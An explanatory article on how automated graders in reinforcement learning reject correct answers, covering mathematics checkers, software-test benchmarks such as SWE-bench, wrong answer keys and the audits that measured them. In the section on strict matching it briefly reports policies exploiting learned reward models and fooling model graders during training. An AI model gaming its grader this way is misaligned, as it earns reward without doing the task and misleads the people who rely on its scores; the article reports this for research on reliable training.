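# Reference-answer brittleness in automated grading for reinforcement learning

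## What does it mean to grade against one reference answer, and how can a correct answer fail?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that leads to success. On many tasks, a program or a second model judges each attempt by comparing it with a reference answer, which is one stored answer, solution or set of tests. Whatever turns an attempt into a reward is called the grader, or a "verifier" in most technical papers. Reference-answer brittleness is a grader's tendency to reject correct responses because they differ from the reference in ways that don't affect correctness.

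A correct answer can fail because it is written differently from the reference. Suppose the reference is 1/3 and the model writes 12/36. The two are equal, but a checker with weak rules for comparing fractions gives 12/36 zero reward, just as it would 2/7. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce its work on unreliable graders. Training on such rewards may push the model away from correct mathematics.

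### The training loop

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the plain form of *ReSyn* (2026), the loop runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a task from a dataset that pairs each question with a way of checking it, such as a reference answer.
2. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several responses to the question. Each response is a sample.
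3. The grader checks every sample.
4. Samples that pass get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Some developers add a reward for following a required format.
5. An update changes the policy's weights, so that rewarded samples become more probable and unrewarded ones less so.

The reference answer affects the policy only through that single number, and nothing else in the training loop corrects the number if it is wrong.

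How hard the update pushes depends on the algorithm. Many experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sample against the others drawn for the same task. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, and the formula appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a group of G samples with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of sample i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

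where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the sample's probability and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy near its starting point.

DeepSeek drew 16 samples per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and the grader accepts all four, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct sample gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the grader rejects one of the four because of how it is written, the mean falls to about 0.19 and the standard deviation to 0.39. The rejected sample gets −0.48, the same as the twelve wrong ones, while the three accepted samples rise to +2.08. Training then pushes the policy away from one correct response and pushes it harder than before towards the three that happened to match the stored form.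 If the grader rejects all four, every reward and advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the task.

The advantage applies to the whole response. The reasoning that led to 12/36 loses probability together with the 12/36.

### What does the comparing

An ordinary reward model takes a question and a response as input. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reference-based reward model as one that also takes a reference answer. Three families of grader fit this definition.

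Rule-based checkers are the usual choice in mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides such a checker into three steps: extracting the final answer from the response, normalising it (for example, by stripping spaces or unifying notation), and comparing the result with the reference. The comparison may be a plain character match or a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical match within some tolerance, then computer algebra. Any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, which is why DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box.

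For code, the reference is usually a set of tests that the policy cannot see and that decide the reward. In programming contests, each test consists of an input and an expected output. *CWM* (2025) trains a code model and counts a program as correct only if it produces the expected output for every test input. For repairs to existing software, the tests come from the software project itself. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that programmers reported and fixed on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has some tests that fail until the problem is fixed and others that check that the fix broke nothing else. The model gets only the problem report and the old code, and its change has to pass every test.

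Model graders are language models that judge a response, usually with access to the reference. DeepSeek combined them with rule-based grading before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever they could check the answer, and a model where the reference was free-form text. How tolerant a model grader is depends a good deal on its instructions. The proof grader in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) receives the problem, a reference solution and the response split into steps. It is instructed to treat the reference as one of several acceptable proofs and to accept other methods, reordered steps and valid shortcuts, but not an invalid derivation that reaches a matching conclusion. Such instructions don't guarantee that the grader will accept every valid solution. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable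 Rewards* (2026) notes that model graders have no structural protection against rejecting valid solutions, unlike fixed checks of necessary conditions, where a failure is reliable evidence of a fault.

### Two errors, and two percentages that look alike

A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, define the rate of each as a conditional probability:

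- false-negative rate = P(reward is 0, given that the response is correct)
- false-positive rate = P(reward is 1, given that the response is wrong)

"Correct" here means what the reward's designer intended, which Gupta and Joshi note is a choice. A response that reaches the right answer by luck after bad reasoning is correct if only the final answer matters, but a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

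Papers on rule-based checkers report two percentages that are easy to confuse. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from correct responses and found that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of them on average. The 38.5% in *TinyV* is therefore not the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which could be very different.

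The share of rejected responses that were correct depends heavily on how good the policy is, so it doesn't reveal the grader's false-negative rate (the share of correct responses it rejects) unless we also know how many responses were correct. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 800 of them correct, and the grader rejects all 200 wrong responses and 125 correct ones. Correct responses make up 38.5% of the 325 rejections, but the false-negative rate is 125 out of 800, or under 16%. If a weaker policy gets only 200 of 1,000 responses right, the same grader with the same false-negative rate rejects about 31 correct responses along with the 800 wrong ones, so correct responses make up less than 4% of its rejections.

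Even researchers misstate this figure. The abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all model-generated responses, though Xu and colleagues state it correctly in the body of the paper. Xin refers to published false-negative rates near 38%, probably meaning the same number.

### Five ways a good response fails

The 12/36 case belongs to the largest and most familiar group, correct answers that differ from the reference only in form. The difference can be trivial, as when Xin found checkers that accept an expression but reject it with a full stop after it. Recognising that two answers match can also take some knowledge of the question. Huang and colleagues mention 0.5π against 90° in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Xu and colleagues sorted the rejections they found into seven classes with 31 subdivisions. In one example, the reference gave the interval (−∞, −5)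 and the model wrote the inequality k < −5.

Some of the rejections in that list may be justified. The list includes 85.71 where the reference was 600/7, and 1.3% where the reference was 1.27%. A teacher who had asked for an exact value would mark both wrong. The answer 12/36 is also wrong if the question asked for lowest terms. Whether a difference in form makes an answer wrong depends on what the task asked for, and many tasks leave that open.

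A question may also have several valid answers while the dataset stores just one. Suppose a task asks for a program that prints any two numbers from a list that add up to 10. If the stored output is "3 7", a correct program that prints "4 6" fails a direct comparison. Contest organisers handle such problems with a special judge, a small program that tests whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one. *CodeElo* (2025) reports that 30 of 100 randomly chosen contest problems required a special judge, but training and test sets have often lacked them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a widely used collection, some solutions the collection lists as correct failed its stored tests.

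Accepting more outputs as correct can let wrong programs pass. The developers of AlphaCode, an early system for contest programming, knew that about a quarter of their validation problems had several right outputs, but they graded against the one that most human solutions gave. They had considered accepting any output that a human solution produced, to reduce false negatives, but *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that this led to significantly more false positives. A proper judge for each problem avoids this tradeoff, but each judge has to be written. In *CodeContests+* (2025), a language-model agent writes them.

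Sometimes the grader enforces a requirement that isn't in the task description. One SWE-bench task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read type hints. The original change added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the task description. A working solution that gives its function a different name therefore fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs. In a second example from OpenAI, the original change fixed three separate problems in the algebra library SymPy, and the tests cover all three even though the task description includes only one.

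Both solutions would still fail under a smarter comparison of answers, because the fault lies in how the task was assembled. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the successor benchmark SWE-bench Pro, traces the fault to the tests, which programmers write to validate one specific change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and not to define what any acceptable solution must do.

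The reference itself can be wrong. If an answer key gives 54 for 7 × 8, a policy that writes 56 gets no reward and a policy that writes 54 gets full reward, so one bad entry causes both kinds of error. Xu and colleagues found three such questions while looking for something else. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Calling this "brittleness" stretches the word a little, since the difference between 56 and 54 affects correctness. But the grader cannot determine whether the answer or the reference is wrong, and 56 gets the same reward as 12/36.

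A response can also decline to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), a study of how this kind of training affects refusals, the reward on an answerable problem is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right therefore earns 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" is not a correct answer, so giving it 0 is not a false negative as defined above. But it is often a better response than a wrong answer, and it earns no more reward.

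A response that challenges the question can also be correct. Suppose a problem asks for the area of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 10 and a height of 6 measured from it. No such triangle exists, because the height onto the hypotenuse can't exceed half the hypotenuse, which is 5 here. But the obvious stored answer is 30, half of 10 times 6, so a model that points out the flaw gets zero. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes a separate set of flawed questions and gives credit only to responses that identify the flaw. This works only for flaws that somebody has already noticed, and the other flawed questions stay in the dataset with ordinary reference answers.

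### Why developers chose strict matching

Developers had good reasons to accept these failures. Rule-based matching takes almost no compute and is deterministic, so the same response always gets the same reward. *StructVRM* (2025) names both advantages and credits the noiseless feedback with fast convergence in training. Xin's comparison of four common set-ups shows that rewards are reproducible only for a given version and configuration of the checker, but that is usually enough within one training run.

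Resistance to gaming mattered more. Reward hacking is when a policy finds ways to earn reward without doing the task. A checker that reads only a boxed number leaves little room for it, since confident prose doesn't affect the grade. In January 2025, DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* that it hadn't used learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. It did use them for general tasks such as helpfulness, which rules couldn't grade. But in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure might lead to hacking.

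Later evidence supports much of this. Huang and colleagues measured the precision of three popular rule-based checkers at above 99%, so an answer they accept is almost certainly right. They also saw policies learn to fool some model graders during training. Gupta and Joshi cite model graders that approved a response containing only a colon. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. Xin found one with a tolerance so loose that it accepted any answer off by one from a reference of 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) still makes the original argument in nearly the same terms, that exact checks are reliable and the policy cannot directly manipulate them.

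Strict matching also worked when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on rule-based rewards alone. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every AIME answer is a plain number, so there are few ways to write a correct answer that a strict matcher would reject. There are many more when the answers are intervals, quantities with units or short phrases.

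## How often do mathematics checkers reject correct answers?

Huang and colleagues tested rule-based checkers on four common mathematics training sets and found that they rejected between 5% and 22% of correct answers. On general science questions, the same checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Other audits of mathematics checkers found rates similar to those for mathematics but differ on the main cause, partly because some study answers written by models and one studies artificial variants of the reference answer.

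### One answer, four places to fail

Huang and colleagues give a trigonometry question whose reference answer is π/4. Even if a policy solves it correctly, its answer must still pass up to four steps, and a checker can make an error at any of them.

A checker first has to find the answer. Usually it looks inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the markup language models use for formulas. If the policy ends with "so the angle is π/4" and no box, a checker that reads only the box finds nothing. Other checkers can fail when the box is still there. Xin gave boxed answers to several checkers, and one accepted 75% of them, another 8% and a third none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as faults, because a checker may expect another program to have removed the box already. But a developer who overlooks this can end up with a grader that rejects nearly everything. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding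 that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalisation removes typing differences that don't change an answer's meaning. For example, the LaTeX commands `\frac` and `\dfrac` both produce fractions and differ only in the printed size. A checker with no rule for `\dfrac` treats `\dfrac{\pi}{4}` as a different answer from `\frac{\pi}{4}`. One checker in Xin's audit rejected ½ for this reason.

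If the two strings still differ, the checker may convert both to decimals and accept the answer if it is close enough. One of Xin's checkers allows a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 0.7854 for π/4 (about 0.785398) but rejects 0.785. Other checkers do little conversion. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to detect errors in models' reasoning, compares MATH answers as numbers only when both are plain numerals, so its rule can't match π/4 with any decimal.

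As a last resort, checkers use computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. It can match π/4 with 2π/8, but in the example from Huang and colleagues the policy wrote 45°, and the rule-based checker rejected it. To equate 45 with π/4, the program also needs a rule that converts degrees to radians, and it has to detect that the question is about an angle. The same paper includes a counting problem whose reference answer is C(n,4), the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The policy wrote out the formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and got no credit either.

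### What one checker rejected in practice

The 38.5% figure in *TinyV* comes from the largest audit of real responses. Xu and colleagues started from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek wrote four responses to each problem, and a popular rule-based checker called Prime Verifier graded them. Xu and colleagues kept the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 mini, re-examined each one. A response counted as correct only if both models accepted it, and 87,000 responses met that standard.

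Xu and colleagues also read 200 of the responses that both models had accepted and found one mistake, so probably few of the 87,000 are wrong answers. The 200 included no responses that either model had rejected, so they can't be used to estimate how many correct answers the models missed. Requiring both models to agree probably increased that number.

The paper doesn't give the total number of correct responses, so the false-negative rate can only be estimated roughly. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million. If nearly all of these responses had a boxed answer, the checker accepted about 774,000. If nearly all the accepted responses were correct, it rejected 87,000 out of 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. Gupta and Joshi list almost the same rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

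These errors cluster on particular problems. The 87,000 wrongly rejected responses came from 40,000 problems, so an affected problem had about two of its four responses wrongly rejected on average. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight responses to the same question. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were independent, and 1 would mean that they always occurred together. They add that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

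Xu and colleagues had Grok 3 mini sort the affected problems by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response. For example, the model wrote "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants", and "1 and 3" where the reference was "1,3". Formatting came second, with differences as small as a space in "2 x" or a missing degree sign after 18.8. Notation came third, as when the reference uses ± for two solutions and the model lists them separately.

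Formatting errors are usually easy to fix by adding another rule. Errors caused by language are harder to fix, because whether "odd" is a complete answer depends on the question, and Prime Verifier compares only the model's answer with the reference answer.

Xu and colleagues continued the audit while training two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems. Each model went through the set 12 times, producing eight samples per problem each time. The share of problems on which Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct sample rose steadily, reaching 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were exploring new answer formats that Prime Verifier didn't recognise.

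The rise isn't good evidence for that, though it may be true. The count is cumulative, so a problem stays in it after a single wrongly rejected sample, and the curve would climb even if the checker's error rate never changed. The rate at each step is more informative. It stayed high throughout training, and on average about 20% of all samples were wrongly rejected. This is probably more than a typical training set would produce, because Xu and colleagues had chosen problems that models rarely passed, and a low pass rate can mean either that a problem is hard or that the checker can't read its answer.

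### Rewriting the reference

Auditing real responses requires a person or model to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, so a checker that rejects one is certainly wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and ran four checkers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Some transformations deliberately changed an answer's meaning, to test whether the checkers would accept wrong answers. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones.

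The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. A program from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics work, which tidies up two strings and compares them, accepted the most, at 95.2%. A cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison accepted 87.3%. Hugging Face's Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% in its default setting, which looks for LaTeX, and 53.8% in a setting for plain expressions. The two settings gave opposite results on half of all rewrites.

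The four percentages cover slightly different inputs, because Xin scored each checker only on forms within its stated scope. This seems fair to the programmers, but the policy loses its reward whenever a checker rejects a correct answer, whether or not the form is in scope. If all 31,266 equivalent rewrites count, Xin's tables imply that the string comparison accepted about 87%, roughly the same as the cascade, and that the plain-expression setting accepted about 42%. The checkers differed sharply on unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Math-Verify's default setting accepted all 2,062, the plain-expression setting and the string comparison rejected them all, and the cascade returned no verdict on any of them.

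The cascade's failures were all of this last kind. It gave a verdict on 87.3% of the rewrites and was right every time, but it couldn't parse the rest. If a training program treats a missing verdict as zero reward, each of these failures becomes a false negative.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74% in its plain-expression setting, partly because the software handles them badly. The default setting rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only spacing or punctuation, and the plain-expression setting rejected 50%. These rewrites also made up half of the test, because a full stop or a line break can follow any answer. Sets failed about as often in the default setting, at 37.5%, but the test included only 634 of them, so they caused less than 4% of that setting's failures. They would cause a much larger share in a dataset made up mostly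 of sets.

Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain these variants at equal rates, so the audit shows which forms a checker can't handle but not how often a policy writes them. This helps explain why the main cause of false rejections is punctuation in Xin and language in Xu and colleagues. No mechanical rewrite would turn "Any odd number of participants" into "odd" with guaranteed equivalence. Without the artificial reference answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string comparison.

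The rewrites that changed the meaning exposed an error in the other direction. The cascade accepts an answer a for a reference r if

$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

The tolerance grows with the reference and reaches 1 at 10,000. In Xin's tests, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 to references of 10,000 or more. The tolerance lets a policy write 85.71 for 600/7, but it would also give full reward to a policy that miscounts by one in a counting problem with an answer of 10,000 or more.

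### Harder questions and stronger models

Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on real responses. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected responses from several models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each matched the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 judgments, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators.

They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it was between 0.98 and 1.00 everywhere. Recall is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, so a recall of 0.92 means a false-negative rate of 8%. It varied much more:

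| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mainly matches strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. Verl's recall averages 0.86 on the four mathematics sets, so it rejects about 14% of correct answers, the same rate that Huang and colleagues give for rule-based checkers in general. The other two average 0.92 and 0.93, so using either one roughly halves the share of correct answers rejected. Switching checkers helps little on the science set. Its questions come from fields such as physics and finance, where answers are more varied and less structured.

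Recall also fell as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. With the Hugging Face checker, it averaged 0.92 on responses from two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on responses from two weaker Qwen models. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models solve more of the complicated questions, whose answers rule-based checkers handle worst. Weaker models get those questions wrong, so the checker is right to reject their answers. The comparison involves only four models, and the reasoning models also write in a different style, so it doesn't establish that a single policy will have more of its correct answers rejected as it improves. But the explanation is plausible, and if it holds, a checker that works well early in a training run may not be good enough later.

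Physicists found much higher rates with a much stronger model. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On 100 questions from PHYBench, the benchmark's rule-based grader accepted an answer to 44 questions and wrongly rejected the answers to another 40. On 100 questions from PRISM-Physics, the corresponding figures were 26 and 48. The graders thus rejected about half of the correct answers on PHYBench and about two thirds on PRISM-Physics. One rejected answer gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

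PHYBench's grader was a poor fit for this test because it awards partial credit based on how many edits separate two expressions, while Ansari and colleagues counted an answer as accepted only if it got full marks. On a third benchmark, UGPhysics, a language model provided a second check on answers, and the reviewers found only three wrongful rejections among 100 questions. When two reviewers looked at the same case, they chose the same label 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

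### When the answer key is wrong

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether a response matched the reference, so their figures leave out every case in which the reference itself was wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes rewards that are wrong because the stored answer is incorrect from those that are wrong because the equivalence check fails. The two faults can be hard to tell apart. For that study, researchers gathered answers that a model had apparently got wrong, to use as deliberately bad references. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of these were correct and had been marked wrong because the original references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

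Even experts can leave their own questions ambiguous. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) contains 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that had not appeared in print. The questions give values for the quantities involved and require numerical answers, to avoid disputes about equivalent formulas. For example, one question asks how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid, and its final version specifies the particle's mass and speed. This removed most of the difficulty, but two questions still left a convention open, so the answer key had to allow for the models' different choices.

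OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, but the first round of grading had marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the original reference solutions, and in each case the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They examined 250 rejected answers from four physics benchmarks. The model was at fault in 12 cases and the grader in 95. In the other 143, the question or its reference was defective. One reference in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The question's author had made an arithmetic slip at the end of a correct derivation, and the answer should have been 2 − √2. In PHYBench, a reference formula for the speed of a flowing medium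 simplifies to zero whatever the inputs.

Of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in the audit, 86 (43%) were defective. The true share could be higher, because reviewers looked only at questions on which the benchmark had rejected the model's answers. Ansari and colleagues put questions with wrong reference answers in the same category as questions that are ambiguous or lack a necessary assumption, so the 43% includes both. Either kind of defect can cause a correct answer to be rejected, but correcting the reference answer fixes only the first kind.

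Audits in mathematics and operations research have found similar rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) revises a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them. *OptiMind* (2025) describes a month-long review of optimisation problems, in which specialists found errors in 50% of one test set and 41% of another. These errors, too, include missing data, ambiguous wording and wrong solutions. Other researchers had already cleaned one of the two sets, and the review found five remaining problems in their version.

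When a program generates the answer key, one bug can affect many answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports a case in a set of tax problems. Under the instructions, a certain amount can't fall below zero, but the program that calculates the final answers leaves this rule out. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so a policy that followed the instructions correctly would have failed on those 27.

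The 40% rate of wrong keys does not necessarily apply to ordinary training sets. Research-level questions are hard even for the people who write them, and a benchmark that selects questions models fail will tend to include those with wrong keys. School and competition problems usually have simpler solutions that more people have checked. But nobody in these studies had experts review a random sample of a large training set, so the rate there is uncertain.

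Developers have mostly used language models to screen training data. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a screening of 38,272 mathematics problems that removed 4,471, or 12%. For 1,623 of these, the main reason was that the reference answer was written in plain prose. Such a reference can be correct, but a rule-based checker is unlikely to match an answer to it.

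*Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a more direct test of answer keys, which its developers ran after noticing that some keys in their reinforcement learning data were wrong or inconsistent. One model solved each question, and a second model compared the result with the key. About 80% of the keys matched on the first attempt. The developers then generated four more solutions to each remaining question and accepted the key if any of them matched, which confirmed another 8%. The other 12% of keys may have been wrong, or the questions may have been too hard for the model. Removing all of these questions would also remove some of the most useful ones for training a stronger policy.

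Agreement with a model doesn't prove that a key is right, because the model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Four extra attempts give the model more chances to match a wrong answer. The reviews by Chandra and colleagues and by Ansari and colleagues could also miss shared mistakes, because most of the questions they re-examined were chosen because the model disagreed with the key.

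## How often do software tests reject correct programs, and does repairing them help?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection for training coding models, and found that 55% had a test that rejects some correct solutions. Models they trained on audited tasks scored two to three percentage points higher on new problems. Wrongful rejections usually have a different cause in code than in mathematics. In mathematics, a better equivalence check could match 45° with π/4, but many software tests require a name or message that the policy could not infer from its input.

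### How a merged fix becomes a task

Most large collections of realistic coding tasks come from the records of GitHub projects. A user reports a problem in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that fixes the problem and usually adds tests, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code. To make a training task, a developer restores the code to its state before the fix. The pull request's change to the program becomes the reference fix, and the new tests become the hidden tests. The policy has to write its own patch, or set of edits, from the issue and the old code.

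Before accepting a task, developers check that the new tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. This catches broken tests and shows that the reward is attainable. But the check covers only one correct solution, usually written by the same person who wrote the tests.

OpenAI's pyreverse example (pylint-4551) passes this check. The issue shows a Python class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, and the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. A policy could add this to the code that already inspects constructors, or write a new helper function under any name. But the hidden tests import the reference fix's helper, `get_annotation`, by name. Renaming that function throughout the reference fix would leave the diagrams unchanged but reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

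Other tests require exact wording. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had noticed that a parameter called `copy` had no effect and asked whether there was a reason. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with a particular message, which the programmers had agreed on in a discussion that the policy can't read. A patch fails this test if it makes the parameter work, or if it deprecates the parameter with a differently worded warning.

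### What audits of the benchmarks found

OpenAI published that example when it first tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague problem statements. Both figures are probably too high, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single strict reviewer could get a task flagged. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

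Many flawed tasks remained anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the task description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

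The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Their tests could also reject many correct fixes while accepting the one that o3 usually writes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. Its 731 public tasks include requirements and interface descriptions written by people, which should have prevented many of these problems. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while engineers working in groups of five identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

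This figure also includes tasks with the opposite fault, so it is not the share that reject correct fixes. In those tasks, the tests cover so little of the requested change that an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the label engineers chose most often. Models can also pass a broken task. The best models already passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory of the published fix may explain others.

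In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released a revised version with 642 tasks. They had repaired 391 of the original 731 and discarded 89, so they found something to change in 66% of the benchmark. The defects were of several kinds:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Tests contradict the instructions | 10 | 5 |
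| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Unstated requirements and contradictions affected 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. Faults in the grading software can also cause correct patches to fail. In one task, every correct patch had to update a configuration file that the hidden tests also updated. The old grader couldn't install its tests over the edited file, so it marked the patch as a failure. Two models lost 44 runs because of this fault.

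Dan and colleagues fixed unstated requirements by adding them to the instructions, leaving the tests unchanged. One task involves vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications on a computer. The instructions required the model to use the folder's name when an application's name was unreadable. Two of the systems they tried reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. The revised instructions state that the `.app` ending should be removed. They discarded a task if its test depended on how the reference fix happened to be written, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution. To check a repair, a second engineer solved the revised task from its text, without having seen the original task or the reference fix. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

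Scores on the repaired benchmark are very high, with Claude Opus 5 solving 99.4% of the tasks. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system tested on the old version, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Part of the increase in scores must come from the extra information in the instructions and from dropping 89 tasks. The models may also have seen the published fixes in training, which the revision can't prevent.

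*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, tested the same small models on both versions of the benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the share of problems solved by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, rose from 31.9% to 39.6% on the old version (about 8 points) and from 48.8% to 70.2% on the new one (about 21 points). The old version seems to have missed much of what the model had learned, though the revision also fixed faults other than stricter-than-stated tests.

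### Testing the tests with other correct fixes

Flaws in a benchmark distort a score, but the same flaws in a training set determine what the policy learns. Zhang and colleagues therefore audited SWE-Gym and required more evidence than an opinion that a test looked too strict. For each task, they proceeded as follows:

1. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. An assertion is a single check, for example that a function returns 5. Each model judged whether the assertion could reject a correct patch.
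2. If either model flagged an assertion, each model wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
3. The models ran the hidden tests on their witnesses. The task counted as flawed if a flagged assertion rejected a witness that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. In 374 cases, mostly because the models' first ratings disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. This cleared 171 tasks.

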